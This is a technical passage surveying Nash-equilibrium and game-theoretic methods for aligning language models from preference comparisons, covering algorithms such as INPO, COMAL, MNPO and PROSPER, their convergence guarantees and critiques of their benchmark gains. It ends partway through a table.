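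Nash-MD does not need to store past policies, but sampling exactly from the mixture is impractical because it also requires a sum over all responses. Munos and colleagues use an approximation, but Zhang and colleagues consider its guarantee unclear. The neural version trains by policy gradient and lets the user separately set the reference's weight in the opponent. A weight of zero gives self-play and a weight of one gives a best response to the reference, but intermediate weights did best in a summarization experiment. Another variant, Nash-EMA, imitates fictitious play with little overhead by playing against a running average of the network's past parameters.

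INPO, from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), starts each update from the same mixture but plays against the current policy, from which sampling is easy. Its loss is

(log(π(w)/π(l)) − ηα log(ρ(w)/ρ(l)) − (1 − ηα) log(π_t(w)/π_t(l)) − η/2)²,

so it needs only a winner and a loser. Liu and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind reduce the KL divergence by a factor of at least 1 − ηα/2 per step, provided η is at most α/(α² + 0.5). With α = 0.1, the largest permitted step guarantees a reduction of about 1%, so halving the divergence may take 70 updates.

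The paper's own experiments use different settings. For one model, 1/η is 0.002 and ηα is one third, so the step size η is 500 and α is about 0.0007. The theorem allows a step size of only about 0.0013. Each round of training probably ends long before the model reaches the distant target set by such a large η, so the real steps are smaller, but the proof does not apply to them.

Most proofs also treat a policy as a list of probabilities, but *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a last-iterate guarantee for online IPO with parameterized policies, which include neural networks.

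The penalized equilibrium that these methods approach can itself be exploitable, as the example with a reference that favors B showed.

### Optimistic updates and moving references

Four newer algorithms borrow methods that earlier researchers developed for games.

ONPO, from Zhang and colleagues, uses optimistic updates, which treat the latest win rates as a forecast of the next ones. Each iteration minimizes two squared losses on the same comparisons, one for the base policy and one for the played policy. This adds training time but requires no extra labels. The bound on the average policy's gap improves to 4√D/T, which becomes informative after about 40 updates when D is 100, compared with 1,600 under the previous bound. The final policy also converges exponentially fast if the game has only one equilibrium.

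EGPO, from Zhou and colleagues, applies the extragradient method to the penalized game and gets close to the original equilibrium if the penalty is small. According to Chen and colleagues, it needs only one gradient step per update, while most other methods must minimize a whole loss function each time. They also report that the number of updates needed to reach a gap of δ grows with 1/δ² for SPPO and with 1/δ for ONPO and EGPO. For a gap of 0.01, that means 10,000 updates versus 100, ignoring constants that may be large.

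MPO and COMAL move the reference in rounds, as DeepMind's Stratego agent did. MPO builds on magnetic mirror descent. The table shows COMAL on the 80/80/60 example, with α = 0.1 and the penalized game solved exactly in each round.

| Round | A | B | C | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.067 |
| 1 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 0.032 |
| 2 | 51% | 13% | 35% | 0.012 |
| 3 | 48% | 11% | 41% | 0.015 |
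| 4 | 43% | 12% | 45% | 0.008 |
| Equilibrium | 43% | 14% | 43% | 0 |

Exploitability rises slightly in the third round. The theorem guarantees only that the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy never increases, and here it falls in every round, from 0.036 after the first to 0.007 after the third. A brief rise in exploitability is therefore not a reason to stop training.

Liu and colleagues also prove that COMAL converges when each round is solved only approximately, as long as the round makes enough progress. They report that the proof for MPO requires exact solutions. In their language-model runs, COMAL used INPO's loss and updated the reference policy every six iterations, after one pass through the training prompts.

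The next table compares the guarantees, all of which assume that the algorithm carries out its updates accurately.

| Method | Opponent | What converges | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO, DNO in theory | Current policy | Average | Original |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current policy and reference | Last iterate | Penalized |
| INPO | Current policy | Last iterate | Penalized |
| ONPO | Current policy, with a forecast | Average, and last iterate if there is only one equilibrium | Original |
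| EGPO | Policy after a trial step | Last iterate | Penalized, near the original if the penalty is small |
| MPO | Current policy, with a moving reference | Last iterate | Original |
| COMAL | Current policy, with a moving reference | Last iterate, if some equilibrium uses every response | Original |

Chen and colleagues list ONPO as converging only on average, although its own paper includes the last-iterate result.

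### A test on three responses

Liu and colleagues compared several algorithms on a game with three responses, a, b and c. Response b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90%, and a beats c 80%. The equilibrium gives a and c a probability of 4/11 each and b a probability of 3/11. All the algorithms started at 20% a, 50% b and 30% c:

- Iterative DPO jumped between policies that almost always gave the same response.
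- Iterative IPO and SPPO moved away from the equilibrium and kept cycling.
- INPO settled down, but at the equilibrium of the penalized game.
- COMAL reached the original equilibrium.

According to the 2024 version of *COMAL*, each round of iterative DPO ends with a nearly deterministic policy, the next round of comparisons reveals a response that beats it, and the policy switches to that response. Plain self-play on rock-paper-scissors behaves in almost exactly the same way.

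The test confirms the theory under favorable conditions, with a strong cycle, an equilibrium that includes every response, and enough samples per iteration to make noise negligible. COMAL was the only tested method to reach the equilibrium, but the test left out ONPO, EGPO and MPO, which might also have reached it.

### Conditions that language models rarely meet

COMAL's theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting policy can produce. Chen and colleagues' December 2025 proof for optimistic multiplicative weights, which needs no penalty, makes the same full-support assumption.

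The full-support condition requires an equilibrium that uses every possible response. It fails for language models because they give some probability to every possible text, including nonsense, which no sensible equilibrium uses. It also fails when one response beats all the others, because the only equilibrium is then to always give that response. Even without bad responses, an equilibrium that uses every response almost never exists when the number of responses is even and the win rates are chosen at random.

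Where the condition does hold, the convergence rate in Chen and colleagues' bound is proportional to the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability, so if that probability is ten times smaller, the guaranteed rate is a thousand times lower, all else equal. Earlier bounds were exponentially worse.

ONPO's last-iterate result requires a single equilibrium, though not full support. Chen and colleagues expect preference games to have many equilibria. One reason is that when people have no preference between two paraphrases, an equilibrium can divide the probability between them in any way.

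An algorithm that fails these conditions may still converge, but nobody has proved that it will, so developers have to check for cycling by testing the final model against stored checkpoints.

### Several opponents, or a schedule

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO; Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these methods to training with a population. Each policy plays against several others. The new policy starts from the geometric mean of its opponents' response probabilities and gives more weight to responses with higher average win rates against those opponents.

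If all the players start identical and share the same preferences, they stay identical, and the method reduces to the basic update. It behaves differently when the opponents are past versions of the policy, as in the main practical variant. The guarantee covers only the average policy. Another variant, in which opponents represent different sources of preferences, has no guarantee.

Adding past opponents also does not stop the spiral. In the 80/80/60 example with η = 1, applying the multiplayer update to the latest two policies, equally weighted, only slows the drift away from the equilibrium from about 0.6% per step to about 0.4%. Optimistic methods subtract the older win rates instead of adding them, which makes the policy spiral toward the equilibrium.

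Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, starts training with the quality score from the paper's hybrid preference model and gradually adds the cyclic part. The policy therefore first learns which responses are generally good.

The schedule can also push the policy in the wrong direction. In the 80/80/60 example, the transitive part alone favors A over B and B over C. After 50 basic updates on that part with η = 1, A would be almost 800 times as common as C, although the equilibrium uses both equally often. C would then need many more updates to recover. A short first phase is therefore safer, especially if the final training stage has only a few iterations.

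### Responses the model rarely gives

All the methods that sample from the current policy have trouble finding good responses that the policy rarely gives. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO fails for this reason. If the total number of samples is below roughly δe^(1/(4α))/4, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the run remains far from the equilibrium. For δ = 0.1, this threshold is 1.8 billion samples at α = 0.01 but only about 6,700 at α = 0.02. At α = 0.1 it is less than one sample, so the result doesn't apply to any actual run.

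This is a worst case, but weak penalties are common in practice. Nan and colleagues' remedy, ENPO, also samples from an "explorer" policy, chosen to expose parts of the game where the learner has little data. A second term in the loss keeps the policy close to its recent responses, so exploration does not destabilize training. ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/α in theory, and a simplified version works with language models. A developer can get some of this benefit by adding responses from other models to the comparisons, although this breaks the assumption that both responses come from the current policy.

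### Finding an equilibrium without training

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) introduces Best-of-Nash, which computes an equilibrium each time a user sends a prompt. It samples N responses from an existing model, compares all pairs with a preference model, finds the equilibrium by linear programming, and draws the answer from it. If the samples are A, B and C, it returns them with probabilities in the ratio 3:1:3. The method works with models whose weights are not public.

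A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with optimistic updates and averages the results, which are only lists of N probabilities.

For Best-of-Nash, Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is 1% and ε is 0.001, the gap is at most 0.3, but the proof requires about 3,000 samples. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 3, which is too large to be informative. Their experiments, in which both methods clearly improved on the base model, are better evidence than the bound.

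For every prompt, comparing each pair of eight samples in both orders takes 56 calls to a preference model. This is reasonable for important questions or a trial, but it takes a lot of compute in a busy service.

### Making the choice

The form of the feedback rules out some algorithms. If annotators rate each response separately, the data cannot contain a cycle, and an ordinary reward model can use the same information. If they only pick the better response, INPO, ONPO and COMAL are suitable, but SPPO would need too many labels. If a fast preference model supplies probabilities, SPPO is also practical.

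Differences in convergence rates don't matter for a run of about three iterations, because the theorems guarantee little after so few updates. INPO is a sensible default because it needs no extra model besides the reference, and its penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the preference model is likely to be accurate. Developers who already train by policy gradient may find Nash-MD easier to add.

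For longer runs, the simplest extension is to update the reference policy during training, as COMAL does, because this can keep INPO's loss. A good time to update it is when the policy stops improving against its stored checkpoints. Each update lets the policy drift further from the original model, so a judge not used in training should check the results. ONPO is worth trying when many comparisons are available, because its forecast is only as accurate as the measured win rates.

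Before adopting any of these methods, a developer can run Best-of-Nash on a few hundred prompts and count how often the equilibrium mixes several clearly different responses. If a single response usually beats all the others, even the basic update will converge to it with small enough steps, and the choice of algorithm matters much less. Frequent mixtures are a reason to repeat the comparisons first, since errors in the preference model can also produce them.

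## Judging the gains reported for language models

Papers on these methods mostly report win rates on benchmarks rather than exploitability. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a common benchmark, the trained model answers 805 prompts, and a language-model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent. Judges tend to favor long answers, so papers usually adjust the raw win rate for length. The adjusted figure, called the length-controlled win rate, is a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

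These figures depend on the opponent and the judge, so only results from the same set-up are comparable. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 5% in Wu and colleagues' experiments and 33% in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, it scores 32% against one opponent and 50% against another.

A win rate against a fixed opponent also doesn't measure how exploitable a model is. In the cycle with uneven odds, suppose the benchmark's opponent always answers B. A model that always answers A wins 80% of the time and the equilibrium mixture wins 50%, so a perfect Nash method would score 30 points lower. If the opponent always answers C, the equilibrium mixture wins 50% and the model that always answers A wins 40%.

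Small differences in win rate may be due to chance. Tsai and colleagues put the standard error of a raw win rate at up to 1.9 points. With errors that large, two models evaluated independently have to differ by about 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models prompt by prompt can detect smaller gaps, but neither calculation includes the variation between training runs. Two models with similar win rates against a third may also differ when compared directly. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were least consistent for models of similar strength.

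### Rebuilding Direct Nash Optimization

In 2026, Tsai and colleagues, a team at the chip-design software company Synopsys, published what they believe is the first independent re-implementation of the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). GPT-4o wrote a "teacher" response to each prompt and rated it alongside five responses from the model in training. It was also the judge and the opponent in these results:

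| Length-controlled win rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| After iteration 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| After iteration 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| After iteration 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| Larger model from the same family | 41.4% | 23.1% |

The gains of 13.6 and 11.7 points are too large to be sampling error, and raw win rates rose by similar amounts. But Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, in 2024, with models that are now old. Average answer length also grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. Nobody has checked whether the length adjustment works for answers that long.

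The trained Llama model outperformed a version of Llama almost nine times its size, but such a result doesn't require a game-based method. Tsai and colleagues cite an earlier case in which SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO, raised Llama 3 8B to 44.7% on the public leaderboard, where the 70B version scored 34.4%.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time, in a separate set of Llama runs:

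| Version | Length-controlled | Raw | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's response wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| Teacher's response always marked as the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| No pairs from earlier iterations | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

The version without earlier pairs started from a different checkpoint and scored 9.9 points lower than a full run from the same kind of checkpoint. Each removal therefore lowered the length-adjusted win rate by about 6 to 10 points. The raw win rate fell by no more than about 3.5 points in any version, and it rose slightly in one. The full method also produced the longest answers, so much of the apparent value of these parts depends on the length adjustment.

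Details of the implementation mattered about as much. Another run used the same rules for choosing pairs but separate scripts and a limit of 2,000 training steps per iteration. It scored 37.7%, which is 6.2 points below the full method in the table and nearly as large a drop as removing the teacher's responses caused. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates, and the resulting scores against an older GPT-4 differed by 5 to 10 points. Their versions of SPPO and online DPO, which they barely tuned, ended slightly below the untrained model. They rightly draw no conclusions about those methods, though they could have reported a 14-point gain over SPPO.

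### How close the method is to repeated DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, raising the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's above its value under a frozen reference model. Its loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula, where a response's score is the scaled change in its log-probability from the reference model.

Tsai and colleagues themselves describe practical DNO, which uses the same loss, as an iterative form of DPO that trains on the model's own samples. In Wu and colleagues' general formula for comparing algorithms, DNO and DPO differ only in whether the reference is the current model or the original one.

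A gain from DNO is therefore not evidence that cycles mattered, especially since DNO's ratings cannot form a cycle within an iteration. Llama also made more than half of its gain, 7.3 of 13.6 points, in the first iteration, when there was no earlier version whose weaknesses it could have forgotten. Mistral made only about a quarter of its gain in the first iteration, but its later gains could equally have come from more training on better samples. Tsai and colleagues state that they did not test the handling of cyclic preferences.

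### Gains when the training signal has no cycles

Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO), which trains a policy against several of its past versions, led the other methods in the main comparison by Wu and colleagues. They trained Gemma 2 9B for three iterations and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. The benchmarks included Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, and MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10.

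| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

The preferences in this experiment came from ArmoRM, a reward model that gives every response a single score, so they were transitive by construction. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method suits complex, non-transitive human preferences, but its lead over INPO must have another cause.

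Tuning may explain some of MNPO's lead over INPO. Wu and colleagues searched over several values of the step size and of the weights on past policies for MNPO, but took INPO's settings from the INPO paper. The lead also varied with the judge. When they repeated the AlpacaEval comparison with three judges, it was 4.8 points with an early GPT-4 Turbo, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 1.0 with GPT-5-mini. Wu and colleagues also highlight that MNPO was the only method to score above zero on the AIME 2024 math competition, but its score of 3.33% is one correct answer out of 30.

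The same pattern appears outside chat. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, adapted INPO to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. For each prompt, they generated eight images, ranked them with five automatic scorers, and trained on the images with the best and worst average ranks. Across two image models and three sets of prompts, the adapted INPO's average win rate against the original model was 1.5 to 5.0 points higher than online DPO's.

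The average rank puts the eight images in a single order, so again no cycle can reach the training data. Online DPO is the special case of Hu and colleagues' formula in which the reference is entirely the original model. The best results came from weighting the original and previous models equally, which suggests that a partly moving reference caused the gain. The five scorers used to choose the training pairs also evaluated the results, so the experiment mainly measures how well each method optimizes those scorers. Even so, on one set of prompts, the larger trained model's images scored higher than the original model's only 46% of the time on CLIP, one of the five scorers, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

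### Other explanations for the gains

Fresh samples from the current model are a plausible cause of the gains because they let training correct the model's current mistakes. In the Llama experiment, DNO without teacher responses still gained 5.3 points over the untrained model. DPO on a fixed dataset gained the same amount, but with different data and a different training budget. Tsai and colleagues propose a fairer test, which they did not run, of training DPO once on the pairs from the first DNO iteration, with as many updates as the full DNO run. Any remaining gap between the two would then come from sampling again. The number of samples matters less, since using one, three, five or seven per prompt changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points.

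The teacher contributes both responses and ratings. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the smaller Llama kept 62% of its gain, and Mistral kept 82% with Mistral Large as the rater. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require a proprietary rater, although nobody recorded which model wrote the teacher responses in those runs.

Stricter filtering of pairs with close ratings had little effect in the range tested. Raising the minimum difference from one point to five cut the number of pairs from almost 149,000 to under 2,000, but win rates stayed within 2.4 points of each other. Every run used a filter, so the test does not show whether filtering helps. Filtering may matter more when the preference model is overconfident. According to *S-SPPO*, SPPO becomes unstable when the model gives one of two responses that mean the same thing a high probability of winning. A method that is less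 affected by such errors could score higher without handling any real cycle.

Judge bias is harder to rule out. In the main DNO runs, GPT-4o wrote the winning response in 23% to 67% of the new training pairs, depending on the model and the iteration, and then judged the trained model. Tsai and colleagues cite a study of how much judges favor models trained on related data. The average effect was about 24% when the judge had generated the data, and 3% to 9% when the judge only belonged to the same family as the model that generated it. These figures come from other experiments, so one cannot simply subtract them from the DNO gains. Changing the annotator does not settle the question either, because GPT-4o was still the judge.

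*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compared the verdicts of its judge, GPT-4o-mini, with one person's on 500 pairs of answers. They agreed on 442, or 88%. That is reassuring about large differences between methods, but the methods in the paper are often only one or two points apart, and a slight bias in the other 12% could produce such a gap.

### The missing control

To show that handling cycles helps, an experiment would have to give a Nash method and a Bradley–Terry method the same data, compute and tuning, then compare their scores separately on prompts with and without confirmed cycles. If handling cycles causes the gain, the Nash method's advantage should be larger on the prompts with cycles. No published study appears to have done this.

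*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* comes closest. It trained different preference models on the same 80,000 comparisons, then used each to train Llama 3.1 8B with the same algorithm, SPPO. The columns show which base model the preference model was built on:

| Preference model and algorithm | Gemma 2B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.1% | 40.6% |
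| General Preference Model, SPPO | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.0% | 40.6% |
| Hybrid, DSPPO | 44.8% | 41.9% |

Bradley–Terry, which cannot represent a cycle, accounts for 60% of the largest gain in the first column and 85% in the second. The General Preference Model, which can represent cycles, adds only 0.2 and 0.6 points. The hybrid model adds 2.9 points with the smaller base model but almost nothing with the larger one. Better judgments of overall quality could explain the 2.9-point gain, since the hybrid model was also more accurate on ordinary benchmarks.

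DSPPO's results also suggest that cycles are not driving the gains, because scores were higher when the cyclic part had less weight. The paper's default schedule gives the cyclic part no weight in the first iteration, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third, while giving the quality score extra weight. With the larger preference model, this schedule scored 41.9%, compared with 40.6% for normal weights throughout and 38.7% for a reversed schedule that starts with only the cyclic part. The differences are small, and the "cyclic" part also contains some information about overall quality.

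These results average over all prompts, so a benefit on only a few of them would be hard to see. Suppose 5% of prompts have a cycle like the one with uneven odds. On those prompts, always answering A wins 40% of the time against the worst-case opponent, and the equilibrium wins 50%. Handling every cycle perfectly would therefore raise the average worst-case win rate by only half a percentage point, and AlpacaEval has far too few prompts to detect a difference that small.

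Testing the cyclic prompts separately makes the effect visible, but finding them takes many labels. Distinguishing 40% from 50% takes about 390 cyclic prompts per method, which means screening about 7,800 prompts if 5% are cyclic. Confirming a cycle with these odds takes about 240 labels, mostly for the close match between A and C, so labeling every prompt in full would take almost 1.9 million. Dropping prompts as soon as one response clearly beats the others would avoid much of that labeling.

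An easier first step is to replace human judges with a fixed preference model. This would show whether the algorithms benefit from cycles when cycles exist, though not how often human preferences contain them. The approach of Hosseini and colleagues selects among sampled responses, so the test would not require training. From the same candidates, one can select the response with the highest Bradley–Terry score, the one with the highest average win rate, or a draw from the equilibrium. The last two use the same preference model, so a difference between them cannot come from one model being more accurate. It could still arise without a cycle, because the response with the highest average win rate does not always beat every other response, so prompts with cycles have to be separated from those without them first.

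## Deciding whether game remedies fit preference cycles

A cycle in a game matters because an opponent can use it. Anyone who learns the ring trick can beat KataGo with it again and again. A language model that answers a question usually has no such opponent. The rival policy in Nash learning exists only during training, and in ordinary use a person sees one answer and never finds out what the alternatives were. (Exceptions include public leaderboards, where people choose between two models' answers, and users who try to make a model misbehave.)

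Exploitability therefore has milder consequences for a language model than for a game agent. A game agent with an exploitability of 0.1 can lose 60% of its games, while the same value for a language model means that 60% of people would prefer some alternative to its answers if they saw it.

### A user who sees the answer first

An equilibrium mixture protects a player whose opponent has to choose without seeing the player's move. Users judge an answer after they have seen it, which changes the calculation. In the 80/80/60 example:

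| Answer given | Best alternative | People who prefer the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 60% |
| B | A | 80% |
| C | B | 80% |

The equilibrium chooses A and C with probability 3/7 each, and B with probability 1/7. If the model answers with this mixture, on average 71% of people would prefer the best alternative to the answer they received, compared with 60% if it always answers A. The mixture is safer when neither side can see the other's choice before choosing, but always answering A is better when the other side can see the model's answer first.

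### The case for an equilibrium

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes an aligned policy as one that no other policy beats, instead of one that maximizes a utility nobody can observe. Such a policy exists even when preferences form a cycle, so developers have a well-defined goal for every prompt.

The strongest argument concerns disagreement between people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. Each user's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, where a response's score is the user's utility for it multiplied by a number β. A training method's distortion is the largest ratio, over all populations of users, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

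For Nash learning, the distortion is about β/2. With β = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and the distortion is about 2.5. No method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user supplies only one comparison, because comparisons show too little about how strongly people feel. For reward-based training and DPO, the distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is twice that of Nash learning. If the policy also has to stay close to a reference model, their distortion can grow exponentially with β, while that of Nash learning stays at about β/2.

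These are worst cases with unlimited data, so the difference for a typical group of users may be small. The result applies to populations with and without cycles, so it is a reason to consider Nash learning wherever users disagree, but it does not show that cycles are the problem.

### Answers chosen at random

An equilibrium may mix several answers for no reason a user would recognize, so someone who asks the same question twice can get different recommendations. Always giving the most probable answer would remove the randomness, but the equilibrium's guarantee would no longer hold.

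Liu and colleagues, who proved that majority cycles become almost certain among many answers, see mixing answers as a benefit. They show that, without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the equilibrium mixes answers exactly when no answer beats all the others by majority. In that case, always giving one answer would ignore everyone who prefers another. As they acknowledge, the argument works best for questions of opinion. Choosing randomly between a right and a wrong answer to a question of fact does not have this benefit.

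Even for opinions, the mixture does not represent people in proportion to their numbers. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, work out the equilibrium for three groups that rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. If each group is smaller than half the population, the probability of an answer is one minus twice the share of the group that ranks it second. With groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, this gives:

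| Ranking | Share of people | Favorite | Probability of the favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45% | A | 60% |
| B, C, A | 35% | B | 10% |
| C, A, B | 20% | C | 30% |

The smallest group gets its favorite three times as often as the middle group does. Changing the payoff does not fully solve this. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no payoff that is a smooth function of the preference probabilities makes the equilibrium match people's preferences exactly. Developers who want proportional answers need a different objective.

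### Noise that looks like a cycle

The other objection is that errors in the measured preferences carry over into the equilibrium. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and beats C 52%, and B beats C 52%. A is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always answers A. If a developer measures A's win rate against C as 49% instead of 52%, the data contain a cycle, and the computed policy answers C 91% of the time and A 6%.

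Small errors in the measured win rates reduce the computed equilibrium's true win rate only slightly. If every measured win rate is within ε of the truth, the equilibrium has a true exploitability of at most ε. In the example, the error is 0.03 and the exploitability 0.027. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* adds that a broad class of payoffs leads to the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so the exact payoff values matter little. However, the payoff has to satisfy certain symmetry conditions, which several current preference models do not guarantee. An error that reverses a close majority can also change the answer completely.

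A penalty makes the policy itself more stable. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, use a bound that limits the shift in the equilibrium to the error in the payoff matrix divided by the strength of the penalty. Developers who weaken the penalty to get closer to the original equilibrium therefore need more accurate preferences.

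### Matching the remedy to the source

An equilibrium is only one of several possible responses to a cycle, and often not the best one. The choice depends on where the cycle comes from:

| Source | How to recognize it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The cycle disappears when people repeat the comparisons | More labels |
| Disagreement between people | Each person is consistent, but the majority is not | An equilibrium |
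| Mixed criteria | The cycle disappears when people judge one criterion at a time | Separate objectives |
| Dependence on context | The cycle disappears within each task or group of users | A policy that takes the context into account |

When labels are too expensive to repeat, an ordinary reward model is a reasonable alternative for noisy data. It discards the cyclic part of the preferences, which helps if that part is mostly error.

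When a cycle comes from disagreement among users, using context can work better than finding an equilibrium. If the input identifies which of the three groups a user belongs to, the model can give everyone their favorite answer, and no cycle remains. Ma and colleagues take a similar approach to model evaluation with NashEval, which learns a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt, a task or a user group, so that a developer can choose which model should handle a request.

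The drawback is that each context has less data, and each person compares only a few models. NashEval uses observed errors to correct its predicted win rates, so small prediction errors have little effect on the result. Ma and colleagues tested it for choosing between finished models, so its value for training a model is unproven. A model also doesn't always have information about who is asking, and some answers, such as a public statement, have to serve everyone at once.

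### Why several criteria break self-play

The usual theory of self-play no longer applies when the criteria are separated. Zhang and colleagues address this problem in *Back to Blackwell*, which also compared checklist judges. They aim for a policy that does well against every opponent on every criterion.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose answer A is always more accurate and answer B is always shorter. One policy answers A with probability a, and its opponent answers A with probability a′. The policy's win rates are

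accuracy: ½ + (a − a′)/2

brevity: ½ − (a − a′)/2.

Only the policy's lower score on the two criteria counts. If the policy has to commit first, its best choice is a = ½, and an opponent that always answers A holds it to 25% on accuracy. If the opponent commits first, the policy can copy it and get 50% on both criteria.

In an ordinary zero-sum game, the order in which the players choose their strategies does not matter as long as both can randomize. Proofs for self-play rely on this result, the minimax theorem. Here the order does matter, and every policy is a best response to itself because any change lowers one of the two win rates. Self-play could therefore stop at any policy, even one that always answers A and loses every comparison on brevity to B.

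A Blackwell winner is a policy with the highest worst-case win rate over all opponents and criteria. It is named after David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in 1956. In the example, the Blackwell winner answers A half the time. Finding one directly would require training an opponent to exploit the current policy, which Zhang and colleagues consider infeasible for large language models. An unrestricted opponent could also make all policies look equally bad.

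### From three players to one

The method of Zhang and colleagues, PROSPER, starts with three players: the policy, its opponent, and an adversary that picks the criterion. A penalty keeps the opponent close to a reference model, and this makes it possible to calculate the opponent instead of training it. On criterion k, the best opponent gives response y′ with a probability proportional to

ρ(y′) × exp(−P_k(π over y′)/β),

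where ρ is the reference model, P_k(π over y′) is the policy's win rate against y′, and β is now the strength of the penalty. The opponent therefore favors the reference responses that the policy has most trouble beating. Suppose there are two equally likely responses, and the policy beats one 80% of the time and the other 40%. With β = 0.1, the opponent gives the harder response 98% of the time. With β = 1, it does so only 60% of the time.

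The adversary that picks the criterion also needs no training. Its best choice is always a single criterion, so the algorithm can check each one. Only the policy remains, and each update works as follows for every prompt:

1. Sample responses from the current policy and from the reference model.
2. Have a judge compare them on every criterion.
3. Find the criterion on which the policy does worst against the calculated opponent.
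4. Score the responses by their win rates on that criterion, with more weight on the reference responses that are hardest to beat.
5. Raise or lower the responses' probabilities to match the differences between these scores.

Zhang and colleagues call the goal a maximum entropy Blackwell winner. They guarantee that some policy in the training run comes close to it, though not necessarily the last one, and only for opponents near the reference model. Their experiments estimated the opponent from just two reference responses per prompt, so the actual opponent was weaker than the theory might suggest.

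### What the ablations show

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts with checklists and compared PROSPER with two simpler versions. One asks the judge for a single verdict on the whole checklist. The other keeps the separate criteria but uses the reference model itself as a fixed opponent. The baseline, RLCF, combines the scores for all checklist items into one reward. GPT-5-mini was the judge for these benchmark results:

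| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| Single verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

Separate criteria helped on Arena-Hard, where PROSPER led the single-verdict version by 5.0 points, or 4.1 after adjusting for style. They made almost no difference on AlpacaEval, where the single-verdict version was slightly ahead after adjusting for length. The calculated opponent helped more on AlpacaEval, adding about 4 points there and at most 1.6 on Arena-Hard.

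The evidence for separate criteria was stronger with a 3-billion-parameter model. The model scored 12.8% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval before training, 7.4% after training on a single verdict, and 20.9% after training with PROSPER. It reached 20.0% when trained against a fixed opponent, so most of the benefit at this size came from the criteria rather than the game.

The RLCF baseline in the table is a version that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt. The 7B checkpoint released by RLCF's developers scored 28.1% after the length adjustment, almost 11 points higher, though PROSPER still clearly beats it. None of the comparisons separates prompts with cycles from prompts without them, so PROSPER's gains may come from more accurate feedback rather than from handling cycles.

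Each update depends on the worst criterion, so a badly written checklist item can also influence training. Developers should check which items PROSPER selects most often before trusting the result.

### One policy answers, another refines

Pásztor and colleagues instead use a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. A "Leader" answers the prompt, and a "Follower" sees that answer and tries to write one that people prefer. The Leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on.

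A user who sees the answer first is in this situation. In the 80/80/60 example, the Leader always answers A, and the Follower replies to any answer with the one that beats it. Without a penalty, there is always a solution in which neither policy randomizes.

The Follower is also useful when one person wants to see more than one answer. Suppose the three groups with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally large, and a user samples until their favorite appears:

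| Answers sampled | Nash policy | Leader and Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
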